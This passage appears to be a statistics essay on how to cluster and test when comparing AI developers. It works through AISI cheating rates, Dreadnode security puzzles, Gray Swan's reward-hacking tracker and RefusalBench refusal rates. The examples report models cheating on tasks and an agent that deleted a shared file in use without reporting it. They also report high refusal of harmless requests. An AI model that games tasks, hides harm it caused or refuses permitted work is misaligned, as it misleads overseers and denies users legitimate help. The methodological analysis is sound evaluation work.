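If the evaluator cares only about these seven developers and their current models, the problem is milder. Differences between the developers' true effects are then fixed, not sampling noise. If those effects average to zero, they cancel in the real total but still enlarge the totals that the bootstrap produces by reversing signs. The test is therefore cautious and tends to reject less than 5% of the time. An analysis that repeated every run several times could give a more precise answer.

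Tasks raise a similar issue, since all seven developers' models were given the same 23. Andreella and Finos examine this type of design in a supplement, where the clusters are people and the tasks are shared test items. Items that are harder or easier for everyone cause no problem. Items that change the effect under test make the clusters dependent, because they move every cluster's result in the same direction. The Dreadnode tasks do differ in this way. On one puzzle the severe prompt lowered the share of models that tried to cheat from 86% to 23%, while on several others hardly any model had cheated without it. The developers' changes are independent only if the 23 tasks are treated as fixed, so the p-value of 0.016 applies to these puzzles. Extending it to other security tasks would require a method that also treats the tasks as a sample.

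## Two developers compared: the UK AI Security Institute's cheating tests

The Dreadnode experiment measured a before-and-after change for each developer, but a comparison between two developers gives only one number, the gap between them. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results that could be used for such a comparison.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers hidden-string security puzzles like Dreadnode's, each with a stated scope. AISI counts a run as cheating if the model takes a shortcut to the goal by going outside that scope or doing something the rules forbid. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. A language-model monitor read every run, and because it can miss cases, AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives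 the five rates and one count, 67 cheating runs out of 475 for GPT-5.4. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives 475 runs for each model, so the other counts can be calculated from the percentages.

| Model | Developer | Cheating runs out of 475 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 67 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 60 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 54 | 11.4% |
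| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 43 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 37 | 7.8% |

Each of the three OpenAI models cheated more often than either Anthropic model. Together, OpenAI's models cheated in 181 of 1,425 runs (12.7%) and Anthropic's in 80 of 950 (8.4%), a gap of 4.3 percentage points.

### One gap, several p-values

If all 2,375 runs are independent, the standard error of the gap is 1.26 points. The gap is then 3.4 standard errors from zero, and p = 0.0007.

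An analyst who treats the models as independent has five numbers instead. The usual two-sample t-test compares the gap between the developers with the scatter of the models around their own developer's average, which gives t = 3.8 on 3 degrees of freedom and p = 0.03. Its standard error is 1.12 points, smaller than the one from the runs. The true standard error cannot be smaller, because a model's rate contains all the noise from its runs plus any real difference between models. The estimate came out low by chance, as estimates with three degrees of freedom often do. The models scatter around their developers' averages with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and noise from the runs alone should produce about 1.4. The data therefore give no sign of real differences between models from the same developer, though five models are far too few to rule out differences of a point or two.

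A permutation test avoids the variance estimate. There are ten ways to assign three of the five models to OpenAI and the other two to Anthropic, and the real assignment gives the largest gap in absolute value. The next largest, −4.0 points, comes from assigning OpenAI the three lowest rates. The p-value is therefore 1/10 = 0.1, the lowest this test can give with three models against two.

Both model-level tests assume that the models are exchangeable, meaning that if the developers do not differ in whatever the analyst is testing, any of the five models could have carried either developer's label. A trait shared by all of one developer's models breaks this assumption. Suppose developers' average cheating rates vary, for many different reasons, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Two developers picked at random would then differ by at least 4.3 points about a third of the time, and their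 models would often separate as cleanly as these five do.

Clustering by developer is the standard protection against such habits. Here it produces numbers that have nothing to do with cheating:

| What the test treats as independent | Test | p |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | z = 3.4 | 0.0007 |
| Models | t = 3.8, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.03 |
| Models | Permutation of the labels | 0.1 |
| Developers | Cluster-robust standard error | 0 (t is infinite) |
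| Developers | Wild cluster bootstrap, restricted, unstudentized | 0.5 |
| Developers | Wild cluster bootstrap, unrestricted, unstudentized | 0 |

### Why two developers give no test

The variable x is 1 for OpenAI's runs and 0 for Anthropic's. The regression has two coefficients for two developers, so it fits each developer's average exactly, and each developer's residuals therefore sum to zero. OpenAI's 181 cheating runs have residuals of +0.873 each, totaling +158, and its 1,244 other runs have residuals of −0.127 each, totaling −158.

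In the cluster-robust formula, x (measured from its mean of 0.6) takes a single value per developer, so it comes out of each developer's sum:

s_OpenAI = 0.4 × 0 = 0 and s_Anthropic = −0.6 × 0 = 0.

The estimated variance is a constant times 0² + 0², which is zero for any data. The t statistic is therefore infinite, or extremely large if rounding error makes the computed standard error slightly greater than zero. Raising the threshold to 12.7, the critical value for a t distribution with one degree of freedom, makes no difference.

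The formula can estimate developer-level noise only from the residuals, which contain none. If something at OpenAI raised the rates of all its models by five points, the coefficient would change by five points and every residual would stay the same. Adding a control that differs between models, such as a capability score, generally makes the standard error positive again but doesn't solve the problem, because a shock common to OpenAI's models still goes entirely into the coefficient.

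The restricted bootstrap fails in the opposite direction. With the coefficient forced to zero, the fitted rate is 261/2,375 = 11.0% for everyone. OpenAI's models cheated in 24.4 more runs than this rate implies and Anthropic's in 24.4 fewer. These two numbers have to be equal and opposite, since residuals around a common average add up to zero. Multiplying them by 0.4 and −0.6 gives contributions of 9.76 and 14.64, and dividing their total by 570, the sum of the squared deviations of x, gives back the gap of 4.28 points. With two developers there are four sign patterns:

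| Sign for OpenAI | Sign for Anthropic | Total | Artificial gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | +24.4 | +4.28 |
| + | − | −4.88 | −0.86 |
| − | + | +4.88 | +0.86 |
| − | − | −24.4 | −4.28 |

Two of the four match the real gap in absolute value, so p = 0.5.

The same happens with any other data. Let a be OpenAI's excess of cheating runs, and let w and 1 − w be the two developers' shares of all runs. The contributions are (1 − w)·a and w·a, which always have the same sign and add up to a. Giving them opposite signs makes the total (1 − 2w)·a or its negative, which is always smaller than a in absolute value. The p-value is therefore 0.5 whether the gap is a tenth of a point or ninety points, unless the gap is exactly zero, in which case everything ties and p = 1. Agreement in sign between developers was the evidence for an effect in the Dreadnode data, but here it is guaranteed by the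 way the contributions are calculated.

Changing the bootstrap's settings doesn't solve the problem. Webb's six-value weights allow 36 patterns instead of four, and ten of them reach the real total, so p = 0.28. But a cancels from that comparison too, and the 0.28 depends only on OpenAI having 60% of the runs. A program that leaves out ties returns p = 0. The unrestricted version also returns p = 0, because its residuals sum to zero within each developer and every artificial gap therefore equals the original one. Studentizing would require dividing by a standard error of zero in every artificial dataset. Depending on the software, an analyst could honestly report a p-value of 0, 0.28 or 0.5 for the same two developers, and would have reported the same figures if Anthropic's models had cheated ten times as often.

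This design violates Assumption 2(iv) of Canay and colleagues because the only control is the intercept, which predicts an x of 0.6 overall but 1 within OpenAI and 0 within Anthropic.

### What is being sampled

In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue that the level of clustering, here runs, models or developers, should depend on how the data were sampled and how the treatment was assigned. Most textbooks base the choice on correlation instead. The paper starts from a finite population that the analyst wants to describe. Chance can enter through which clusters are in the sample, which members of those clusters are in it, and which members receive the treatment. Clustering is necessary if the population contains clusters that the sample leaves out, or if the treatment is assigned to whole clusters together. Correlation between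 residuals within a cluster is neither a sufficient nor a necessary reason to cluster.

In an earlier version of the paper, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) simulated an extreme case with ten million people in 100 clusters. The treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half of the clusters and lowered it by 1 in the other half, so its average effect was zero. They sampled about 1% of the people at random and flipped a coin for each person to decide who was treated. The clustered standard error was 0.100 and the ordinary one 0.004, yet the ordinary one gave accurate confidence intervals over 10,000 repetitions. Every sample included people from all 100 clusters, so the large differences between clusters did not add chance variation to the estimate. If the 100 clusters had been drawn from thousands, a different draw would have given a different average, and the larger standard error would have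 been appropriate.

The data cannot distinguish these two situations, so information about whether the clusters are a sample "must come from outside the sample," as Abadie and colleagues put it. They derive a corrected variance for the case in between, where the data cover a large share of the clusters. In census data on 2.6 million Americans, the standard error for the effect of college on log earnings is 0.0012 without clustering, 0.0269 with clustering by state and 0.0035 with their correction. The correction compares treated and untreated people within each cluster, so it cannot help when the variable under test is the developer.

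For the AISI results, then, the right level depends on what the analyst wants to claim.

The narrowest claim is that these three OpenAI models cheat more often on AISI's tasks than these two Anthropic models. The data include both developers and all five models, so there is no sampling uncertainty above the level of tasks, and the run-level p-value of 0.0007 is roughly right. It is only approximate because the choice of tasks may also matter. AISI doesn't break its rates down by task, but a hypothetical breakdown shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 20% of the variance in a run's outcome comes from differences between tasks that affect every model equally, 10% from how particular models respond to particular tasks, and 70% from chance in the individual run. The 20% cancels when all the models face the same tasks. If the analyst cares only about this set of tasks, the 10% is not noise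 either, and z rises from 3.4 to 4.1. If the tasks represent a wider class of security tasks, the 10% is multiplied by the number of runs per task. In that case, z is 3.1 with 95 tasks run five times each, but only 1.9 with 19 tasks run 25 times each, which is not significant at the 5% level.

A buyer or a regulator probably wants to know instead whether OpenAI's next model will cheat more than Anthropic's next one. For that question, the tested models are a sample from each developer's process for making models, and the relevant noise is the variation between models. The t-test gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 7.9 points for the gap between the two processes' averages. A prediction for one new model from each developer is much less certain, because each model will differ from its developer's average. The gap between the two new models should lie between −2.3 and +10.9 points, so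 Anthropic's model could cheat more.

Even this wide interval depends on the next model coming from the same process as the last few, and developers change their processes. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 19 models refuse requests for help with protein design. Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.9%, 33.3% and 32.3% of harmless requests. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%, although an analyst who treated the first three as independent draws would have predicted between 30% and 35% for another Anthropic model. Successive models can agree closely because they were developed in the same way, so their agreement is weak evidence about a model developed differently.

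AISI concludes that cheating is "substantially shaped by the specifics of the techniques used to train the model", because more capable models did not cheat consistently more or less. That may well be true, but it doesn't establish that a technique Anthropic uses and OpenAI doesn't caused the 4.3-point gap. A technique that a developer applies to all its models is a treatment given to a whole cluster, so the relevant sample size is the number of developers, which is two. The developers also differ in their training data, their base models and much else, any of which could produce the gap.

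There is also some evidence that the gap isn't a stable trait of the two companies. In the Dreadnode data, which cover other puzzles and use a different audit, Anthropic's models tried to cheat in 44% of runs under the baseline prompt and OpenAI's in 33%. Under the severe prompt the order reversed, with Anthropic's models at 7% and OpenAI's at 9%. Testing a technique would take many developers, some that use it and some that don't. It would also help a great deal if a single developer trained otherwise identical models with and without the technique, because that developer would provide its own comparison.

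### How AI evaluations cluster now

Most evaluation papers that cluster do so by question, which suits claims about particular models. The practice owes much to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide written at Anthropic. Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a larger imaginary population, and the models as fixed. When questions come in groups, such as several about one passage of text, Miller recommends clustering the standard error by group. On results from Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one for DROP, a reading test, and 1.88 times for MGSM, which asks the same mathematics problems in several languages. Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question, so that difficulty common to both cancels, and warns against treating repeated answers to one question as if they were answers to separate questions.

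Clustering by question usually yields hundreds of clusters, enough to make large-sample theory plausible, but many newer safety benchmarks are smaller. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compares methods on small benchmarks with grouped questions and finds that only a Bayesian model with a term for the groups gives intervals with the right coverage across sample sizes. The researchers knew of no ready-made frequentist method for such data, though an inverted wild cluster bootstrap is arguably a candidate.

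*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's approach to any number of models. Each model gets a fixed effect, and questions and groups of questions get random effects. The main addition is a correction for the number of comparisons. In simulations with four equally good models, uncorrected tests of all six pairs produced at least one false finding 19% of the time. In an application to six small models on 1,497 exam questions, five of the 15 pairs differed at the 5% level, and three of those still differed after correction. In the same analysis of AISI's five models, with runs treated as independent, three of the ten pairs differ before correction, and only GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview differ after it. So the evidence that the developers' pooled rates differ is much stronger than the evidence for most individual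 pairs. The six models in the paper's application come from only three developers, which is not a problem as long as the conclusions are only about those six models.

Two papers from 2026 show how the choice of clusters affects estimates of uncertainty. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranks models by their research proposals, using 1,200 pairwise comparisons in 200 groups that each share a literature context. Resampling groups instead of pairs widened the confidence intervals by 11 to 27% but did not change the ranking. The effect was larger in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which has only 20 test items. For one result on compliance with harmful requests, the p-value rose from 0.025 to 0.18 when the researchers resampled whole items. They attributed the rise to a few resamples with almost no variation in the outcome, which made the standard error unstable,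 and kept 0.025 as their main result. Their explanation is plausible because 99.5% of the resamples gave an effect in the same direction. But even if the bootstrap p-value is unreliable, 0.025 may also be wrong, because it relies on a large-sample approximation.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* resamples tasks, and then runs within each task, to estimate how long a security task a model can complete. That is the right procedure for a claim about one model's ability on tasks of a certain kind.

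The wild cluster bootstrap has appeared in AI research a few times. *Computer says 'no'* (2023), an audit of ChatGPT for bias against job candidates, applied it with job vacancies as the clusters. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, asked eight models who usually performs each of 22 jobs and household tasks, then had them write stories and scripts about people doing the same things. The characters were more often male than the direct answers implied. With the 22 roles as clusters, ±1 weights and the null hypothesis imposed, the bootstrap gave p = 0.0018, against 0.0002 from the ordinary clustered test. Twenty-two clusters allow over four million sign patterns, enough for very small p-values. The result generalises to other roles but is weaker evidence about other models, since four of the eight have names that include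 Llama, Meta's model series.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, study how far top leaderboard scores overstate the winners' ability. Their main method assumes independent tasks, which is doubtful for SWE-bench, a set of programming problems in which many tasks come from the same code repository. As a check, they use a wild cluster bootstrap with repositories as the clusters. For one SWE-bench leaderboard with only three repositories, they sensibly call the result a sensitivity diagnostic, since three clusters can never give a p-value below 0.25.

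No published AI evaluation seems to use developers as the clusters, with this bootstrap or any other method. RefusalBench comes closest. Weidener and colleagues estimated that the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for other developers' models. With standard errors clustered by prompt, the 95% confidence interval ran from 14.6 to 30.3. They then clustered by model instead, because the variable "made by Anthropic" changes only between models. The interval became 5.7 to 77.6, and the standard error on the logarithmic scale was 3.6 times as large. In a hierarchical model, the estimated variance between AI models was about three times the variance between prompts.

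Weidener and colleagues call the wider interval "the honest answer to the unit-of-analysis question". By the reasoning of Abadie and colleagues, which interval is right depends on the claim. For a claim about the 18 models in the regression as they stood in May 2026, the prompts are the only sample, so the narrow interval is adequate. For a claim about Anthropic as a developer, even the wide interval is too narrow, because it treats Anthropic's four models as independent evidence. Of those models' refusals, 99.8% carried the same reason code, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign of a common policy filter rather than case-by-case reasoning by each model. If the four models share a filter, they are closer to one observation than to four. Clustering by developer would leave twelve clusters, with Anthropic as the only treated one.

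## One developer, or one group of developers, against the rest

Comparisons of AI models often single out one developer, as RefusalBench did with Anthropic. When one company ranks at the top or bottom, readers want to know whether its models really differ from everyone else's. With more than two developers, there is some chance of answering this, because the others give some idea of how much developers vary. The wild cluster bootstrap uses that information poorly. Other tests use it better, but they require assumptions about the singled-out developer that can hardly be checked against the data.

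### Gray Swan's reward-hacking results

A ranking from December 2026 shows the difficulty. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a benchmark of reward hacking, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It scores each of 20 models by averaging its cheating rates in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

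| Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1%, two more models at 4.1% or less |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 4.1%, Claude Opus 5 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%, another Gemini 4 model 19.5%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 50.9% |
| Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot and possibly others | four open-weight models, from 16.6% to 44.1% |

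The names in the last row come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Z.ai is the company listed as Zhipu in the Dreadnode data.

OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest rates, and the two companies account for at least eight of the 20 models. If they have exactly eight, the chance that a random shuffle of the 20 rates would give their models all seven of the lowest is 1 in 9,690. But that calculation treats the models as exchangeable, as the permutation test on AISI's five models did. If we count developers instead of models, two of the seven named companies in the ranking did well.

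### The restricted bootstrap with one developer singled out

Economists call a cluster treated if the variable under test is switched on there. James MacKinnon and Matthew Webb found that when few clusters are treated, the restricted version of the wild cluster bootstrap rejects far too rarely and the unrestricted version far too often. An example with six equally large developers shows why.

Let y₁ to y₆ be the developers' average rates, and suppose we compare developer 1 with the other five. The regression coefficient is the gap D = y₁ − m, where m is the average of the other five. The restricted regression gives every developer the same fitted value, the overall average m + D/6. Developer 1's residual is therefore 5D/6, and the residual of any other developer j is (y_j − m) − D/6.

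The variable x, measured from its mean, is 5/6 for developer 1 and −1/6 for the others. Multiplying the residuals by x gives the developers' contributions to the total:

- developer 1: 25D/36
- each other developer j: (D/6 − (y_j − m))/6

The other five developers' deviations from m sum to zero, so the five together contribute 5D/36. Developer 1 contributes five-sixths of the total. Reversing the sign of its residual reverses nearly the whole gap, while reversing only the others' signs moves the artificial gap slightly above or below the real one. The bootstrap therefore compares the real gap with many artificial gaps of about the same size, because they contain the same residual.

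As in the first example with six developers, the 5% test rejects only if all six contributions have the same sign. If D is positive, developer 1's contribution is positive, and developer j's is positive only if y_j − m is less than D/6. So the restricted test rejects at the 5% level only if

D > 6 · (y_j − m) for every other developer j.

Developer 1 must be the only one of the six on its side of the overall average. Equivalently, the gap must exceed, in size, six times the largest amount by which any other developer departs from the others' average in developer 1's direction. Studentizing does not change this rule.

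This condition is very hard to meet. If the six averages are independent normal draws with the same spread, developer 1 meets it by chance in 0.4% of datasets, far below the 5% that a 5% test allows. Real differences rarely meet it either, so the test usually misses them. The problem is worse for low rates, because a cheating rate cannot fall below zero. A developer that never cheats would be significantly better than the other five only if each of their rates were above five-sixths of the average of those five rates.

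Adding developers does not help much. With 20 equally large developers, the singled-out one accounts for 19/20 of the total, and the gap has to be about eight times the standard deviation between developers before the test rejects. A gap of two standard deviations, which would be borderline in a reasonable test, gives a p-value of around 0.33.

A larger group does help. When the analyst compares a group of developers with the rest, the 5% test with six developers rejects only if the overall average separates the two groups completely. With normal draws of equal spread, this is how often that happens by chance:

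| Developers in the group, out of six | False rejections at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 3.0% |
| 3 | 5.3% |

An even split is therefore close to what the test promises, and the failure is mostly a problem of singling out one developer.

### The unrestricted bootstrap

The unrestricted regression fits developer 1 with its own average, so developer 1's residuals sum to zero, as both developers' residuals did in the AISI comparison. Flipping their signs doesn't change the artificial gap, so the bootstrap treats developer 1's average as if it had no noise. All the variation in the artificial gaps comes from the other five developers.

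Sign flips can move the bootstrap gap away from the observed gap by at most the mean absolute deviation of the other five developers, which is the average distance between their rates and m. The unstudentized p-value is zero if the observed gap is larger than this and at least 4/64 if it is smaller. The 5% test therefore rejects whenever developer 1's rate is farther from m than the other five rates are on average. If the rates are normal draws with equal spread and there is no real difference, this happens in just over half of datasets. Studentizing makes rejection harder, but developer 1 still contributes nothing to the standard error.

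The ordinary cluster-robust test has the same defect, which *Inference with few treated units* measures in a simulation. The simulation compares one to five treated units with 100 untreated ones, all drawn from a standard normal distribution. It tests at the 5% level with a heteroskedasticity-robust standard error, which is equivalent to clustering when each unit is one cluster average. The test falsely rejected in 84% of datasets with one treated unit, 35% with two, 22% with three, 16% with four and 15% with five. With one treated unit, the true variance of the estimated difference was about 99 times the average variance estimate. The problem depends on the number of treated units, not their share, so adding developers to the ranking would not fix a comparison of one company with everyone else. The review recommends against reporting cluster-robust standard errors when only one cluster is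 treated.

### The same tests on Gray Swan's rates

The rule can be illustrated with Gray Swan's numbers for one model from each of six developers: GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%, Grok 4.7 at 50.9%, and the two open-weight models at the ends of the range reported for such models, 16.6% and 44.1%. This assumes that the two open-weight models come from different developers. The average is 20.75%.

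| | OpenAI against the other five | xAI against the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, percentage points | −23.9 | +36.2 |
| Cluster-robust standard error, t distribution | p = 0.051 | p = 0.005 |
| Restricted bootstrap, unstudentized | p = 0.34 | p = 0.25 |
| Unrestricted bootstrap, unstudentized | p = 0 | p = 0 |

OpenAI's rate is 23.9 points below the average of the others, but Claude Fable 5.2 is 20.6 points below that average. Under the rule, OpenAI's gap would have to exceed 124 points, and xAI's would have to exceed 176 because of the open-weight model at 44.1%. Both are impossible, since two percentages can differ by at most 100 points. The test fails to reject wherever the two open-weight models fall in their range. Claude Fable 5.2 always stays below the overall average and at least one open-weight model stays above it, so neither OpenAI nor xAI is ever the only developer on its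 side of that average.

The distance between OpenAI's two bootstrap p-values, 0.34 and zero, is the warning sign for which Roodman and colleagues recommend running both versions.

### Borrowing the noise from the other developers

One developer's average contains no information about its own noise, so any working test has to get that information elsewhere. The simplest option is to assume that the singled-out developer's average is as noisy as the others' and estimate the common spread from the other developers. With normal errors, this is the ordinary two-sample t-test on six numbers, one against five. It gives p = 0.36 for OpenAI and p = 0.13 for xAI. *Inference with few treated units* reports that, in its simulation with 100 untreated units, a test using a variance estimate pooled in this way has about the right size even with one treated unit.

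*The Wild Bootstrap for Few (Treated) Clusters* (MacKinnon and Webb, 2018) proposes a remedy, the subcluster wild bootstrap, that rests on a similar assumption, though less obviously. The analyst still computes the standard error by developer but flips a separate coin for each smaller unit, such as a model, a scenario or a single run. With one coin per run, this becomes the ordinary wild bootstrap, which ignores the correlation within developers.

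Separate coins make the artificial developer averages too stable, a problem that clustering is meant to prevent. This does not distort the t statistic if all developers have the same number of runs and the same correlation between those runs, because the artificial gap and its artificial standard error are then too small by the same factor, which cancels from their ratio. Developer 1's average still varies from one artificial dataset to the next, and the standard error omits that variation, as it does in the real data. The other versions do not reproduce this feature. For six equally large developers with many runs and normal errors, the correct 5% threshold for the cluster-robust t statistic is about 6.9. Using the t distribution's threshold of 2.57 instead gives false alarms about 36% of the time.

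Nothing cancels here unless the statistic is studentized. The subclusters would also have to be scenarios or runs rather than models. Grok 4.7 is the only xAI model with a reported rate, so drawing one random sign per model would give xAI a single sign, and the original problem would return.

MacKinnon and Webb found that the ordinary wild bootstrap can work remarkably well when every cluster is either wholly treated or wholly untreated and all clusters are of similar size. They were less hopeful about difference-in-differences regressions, which compare the change in treated clusters with the change in the others, because the corresponding condition is unlikely to hold. An evaluator would use this kind of regression to test whether one company's models improved more than its rivals' after a policy change.

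Equal noise is a strong assumption to make about the one developer that looks unusual. If developer 1's average has twice the standard deviation of the others', the test with a threshold of 6.9 rejects a true null hypothesis 21% of the time instead of 5%. No amount of data on the other five developers would reveal this difference in noise.

*Inference with few treated units* groups the alternatives by their source for the missing information. Methods that use the untreated units generally allow any dependence over time, but they restrict how the errors of treated and untreated units may differ, and often need many untreated units. Methods that use the treated unit's own past allow its errors to have their own variance and to be correlated with other units' errors, but they need many earlier periods and errors that behave the same way throughout. Both groups usually also restrict how much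 the treatment effect may vary.

An AI developer's own past releases are not a much better basis for inference than its rivals' releases. A company has perhaps a dozen comparable releases, often fewer, and the jump in refusals at Claude Opus 4.7 shows how abruptly the process behind them can change. With several treated developers, an analyst can assume symmetric errors and effects instead of equal noise. The review warns that such methods have low power when there are very few treated units, so a method designed for one treated unit may still be preferable if its assumptions seem reasonable.

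### Permuting the labels

A permutation test, like the one on AISI's five models, also uses data from the other developers, but it does not require normal errors. Here the analyst regroups developers instead of models. The p-value is the share of groups of the same size, including the real one, whose gap is at least as large as the real group's.

Swapping labels between developers is justified by exchangeability, which means that if group membership makes no difference, the swap leaves the joint distribution of their rates unchanged. The restricted bootstrap relies on sign symmetry instead, and neither condition implies the other. For example, if most developers have cheating rates near 5% and a few, unpredictably, have rates near 50%, the rates are exchangeable, but a developer's deviation from the average is not symmetric because large upward deviations have no downward counterpart. Sign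 symmetry can also hold without exchangeability. This happens if an intervention has no effect and the measured changes are symmetric around zero, but one developer's change has a standard deviation of 2 points and another's has a standard deviation of 20.

Sign symmetry also needs a quantity whose centre is known under the null hypothesis. A change is centred on zero, but the analyst has to estimate the centre for a developer's level of cheating from the other developers. Hagemann (2019), in *Permutation Inference with a Finite Number of Heterogeneous Clusters*, notes that sign-flipping tests can therefore handle treated and untreated clusters only by pairing them, which halves an already small number and leaves the choice of pairs to the researcher. Six developers would make three pairs, and the smallest possible p-value would be 0.25.

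Permutation tests have a minimum of their own. With one developer singled out from G there are only G choices, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/G, and a 5% test requires 20 developers. Larger groups have more combinations:

| Developers (G) | One against the rest | Two against the rest | Three against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/6 = 0.167 | 1/15 = 0.067 | 1/20 = 0.05 |
| 7 | 1/7 = 0.143 | 1/21 = 0.048 | 1/35 = 0.029 |
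| 8 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 1/28 = 0.036 | 1/56 = 0.018 |
| 9 | 1/9 = 0.111 | 1/36 = 0.028 | 1/84 = 0.012 |
| 10 | 1/10 = 0.1 | 1/45 = 0.022 | 1/120 = 0.008 |

These p-values assume a direction chosen in advance. A two-sided test also counts groups with an equally large gap in the opposite direction. When three developers are compared with three others, such a group always exists because swapping the two sides reverses the gap, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.1.

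In the illustration with six developers, OpenAI has the lowest rate, so its one-sided p-value is 1/6. Its two-sided p-value is 3/6, because xAI and the open-weight model at 44.1% are both farther from the rest than OpenAI is. For xAI, the p-value is 1/6 either way. The permutation test can't reach significance here, but its p-values have a clear meaning. The 1/6 for xAI means that one of the six developers had to come last, and xAI did.

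### Groups chosen after the results

A group of two developers can produce a smaller p-value than a single developer can. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have the two lowest rates among the seven named companies, using each company's lowest reported rate. Of the 21 possible pairs, theirs therefore has the largest gap below the other five, so p = 1/21 = 0.048. If they had the two lowest rates among nine developers, p would be 1/36.

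This p-value is worthless if the analyst chose the pair after seeing the ranking. Picking the two developers with the lowest rates and then permuting the labels gives p = 1/21 every time, whether or not anything distinguishes those two companies, so the false-alarm rate at the 5% level is 100%. A valid test would repeat the selection in every permutation, each time comparing the two lowest developers with the rest. But shuffling the labels does not change which rates are lowest, so the gap is always the same and p = 1.

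An analyst who considered only three groupings before settling on the most striking one can safely correct for that choice by multiplying the p-value by three, which turns 1/36 into 0.083. The choice of metric matters too, because the 17 benchmarks in Gray Swan's tracker do not all favour the same companies. On indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, InternetUA reports the lowest rates for two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon (2.3%) and Gemini 4 Carbon (2.5%), with the Claude models close behind.

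To address the selection problem, an analyst could name the pair now and test it on the next set of models. The result would be good evidence on whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models keep cheating less than others, but not for a claim about what the two companies have in common, such as a greater investment in safety training. Whatever lowered their rates this time, including causes unrelated to safety training, probably persists in their next models, so the new data would repeat the two developer-level draws that led the analyst to choose the pair. To test the shared property, the analyst needs data from other developers that have it.

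The alternative is a grouping that comes from outside the data. One example is open weights, because a developer's decision to publish a model's weights is known before anyone measures cheating. Of the seven named companies, Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot are in the ranking with open-weight models and the other four with closed ones. There are 35 ways to choose three companies of seven, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/35, or 0.029. The actual p-value is larger because xAI's Grok 4.7, which is labelled closed, has a higher cheating rate than any of the open-weight models. Replacing any one of the three open-weight developers with xAI therefore gives a group with a higher average. Those three groups and the real one make at least four out of 35, so p is at least 0.11.

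The earlier cheating data are another reason not to read much into the pairing of OpenAI and Anthropic. In the Dreadnode experiment, which used different models and tasks, DeepSeek and Google had the lowest cheating rates under the baseline prompt, and Anthropic had the highest. An evaluator who had used those results to choose the most honest developers in advance would not have chosen this pair.

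### Unequal spread

Even when the group is chosen in advance, the comparison requires exchangeable developers, and Gray Swan's results give reason to doubt that they are. Google's reported rates span 54.8 points, from 8.0% to 62.8%, while OpenAI's four lowest-scoring models lie within 3.3 points of one another. If Google's average is noisier than OpenAI's, swapping their labels changes the joint distribution even when no developer is better than another in the long run.

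The false alarm rate depends on whether the developer being singled out is noisier or more stable than the rest. If its average varies far more than everyone else's, it will nearly always be at one end of the ranking, and half the time that will be the end the analyst is testing. With nine developers, a test that should give false alarms 11% of the time then gives them up to 50% of the time. If the singled-out developer is unusually stable, it will rarely be at either end, and the test gives false alarms less often than it should. The same happens with groups. When both developers in a group of two are very noisy compared with the other seven, both averages land above the rest in 25% of datasets, and each of those datasets gives a p-value of 1/36.

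Some of the difference in range between Google's models and OpenAI's comes from the scale, because rates near zero have little room to vary. On the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the rate divided by one minus the rate), Google's range is 3.0 and that of OpenAI's four models is at most 1.7. The ratio of the two ranges falls from about 17 on the original scale to less than 2. Using log odds is therefore an easy way to make exchangeability more plausible, though it changes the null hypothesis slightly, since averages that are equal on one scale may differ on the other. Developers with different numbers of models also have averages of different precision, which changing the scale does not fix.

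Hagemann's adjusted permutation test allows the variance to differ arbitrarily across clusters. It uses one estimate per cluster and assumes that these estimates are independent and approximately normal, with a common mean under the null hypothesis. The statistic is the plain difference between the two groups' averages. The analyst permutes the labels as usual but applies a stricter threshold, which Hagemann chose to keep the false-alarm rate below the nominal level even for the worst combination of variances.

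Such a threshold exists because unequal variances can do only limited damage. Let the two groups have q₁ and q₀ clusters. Hagemann proves that the real grouping gives the single largest gap, in a chosen direction, with probability at most

1/2^min(q₁, q₀) + 1/2^(max(q₁, q₀) + 1) − 1/2^(q₁ + q₀).

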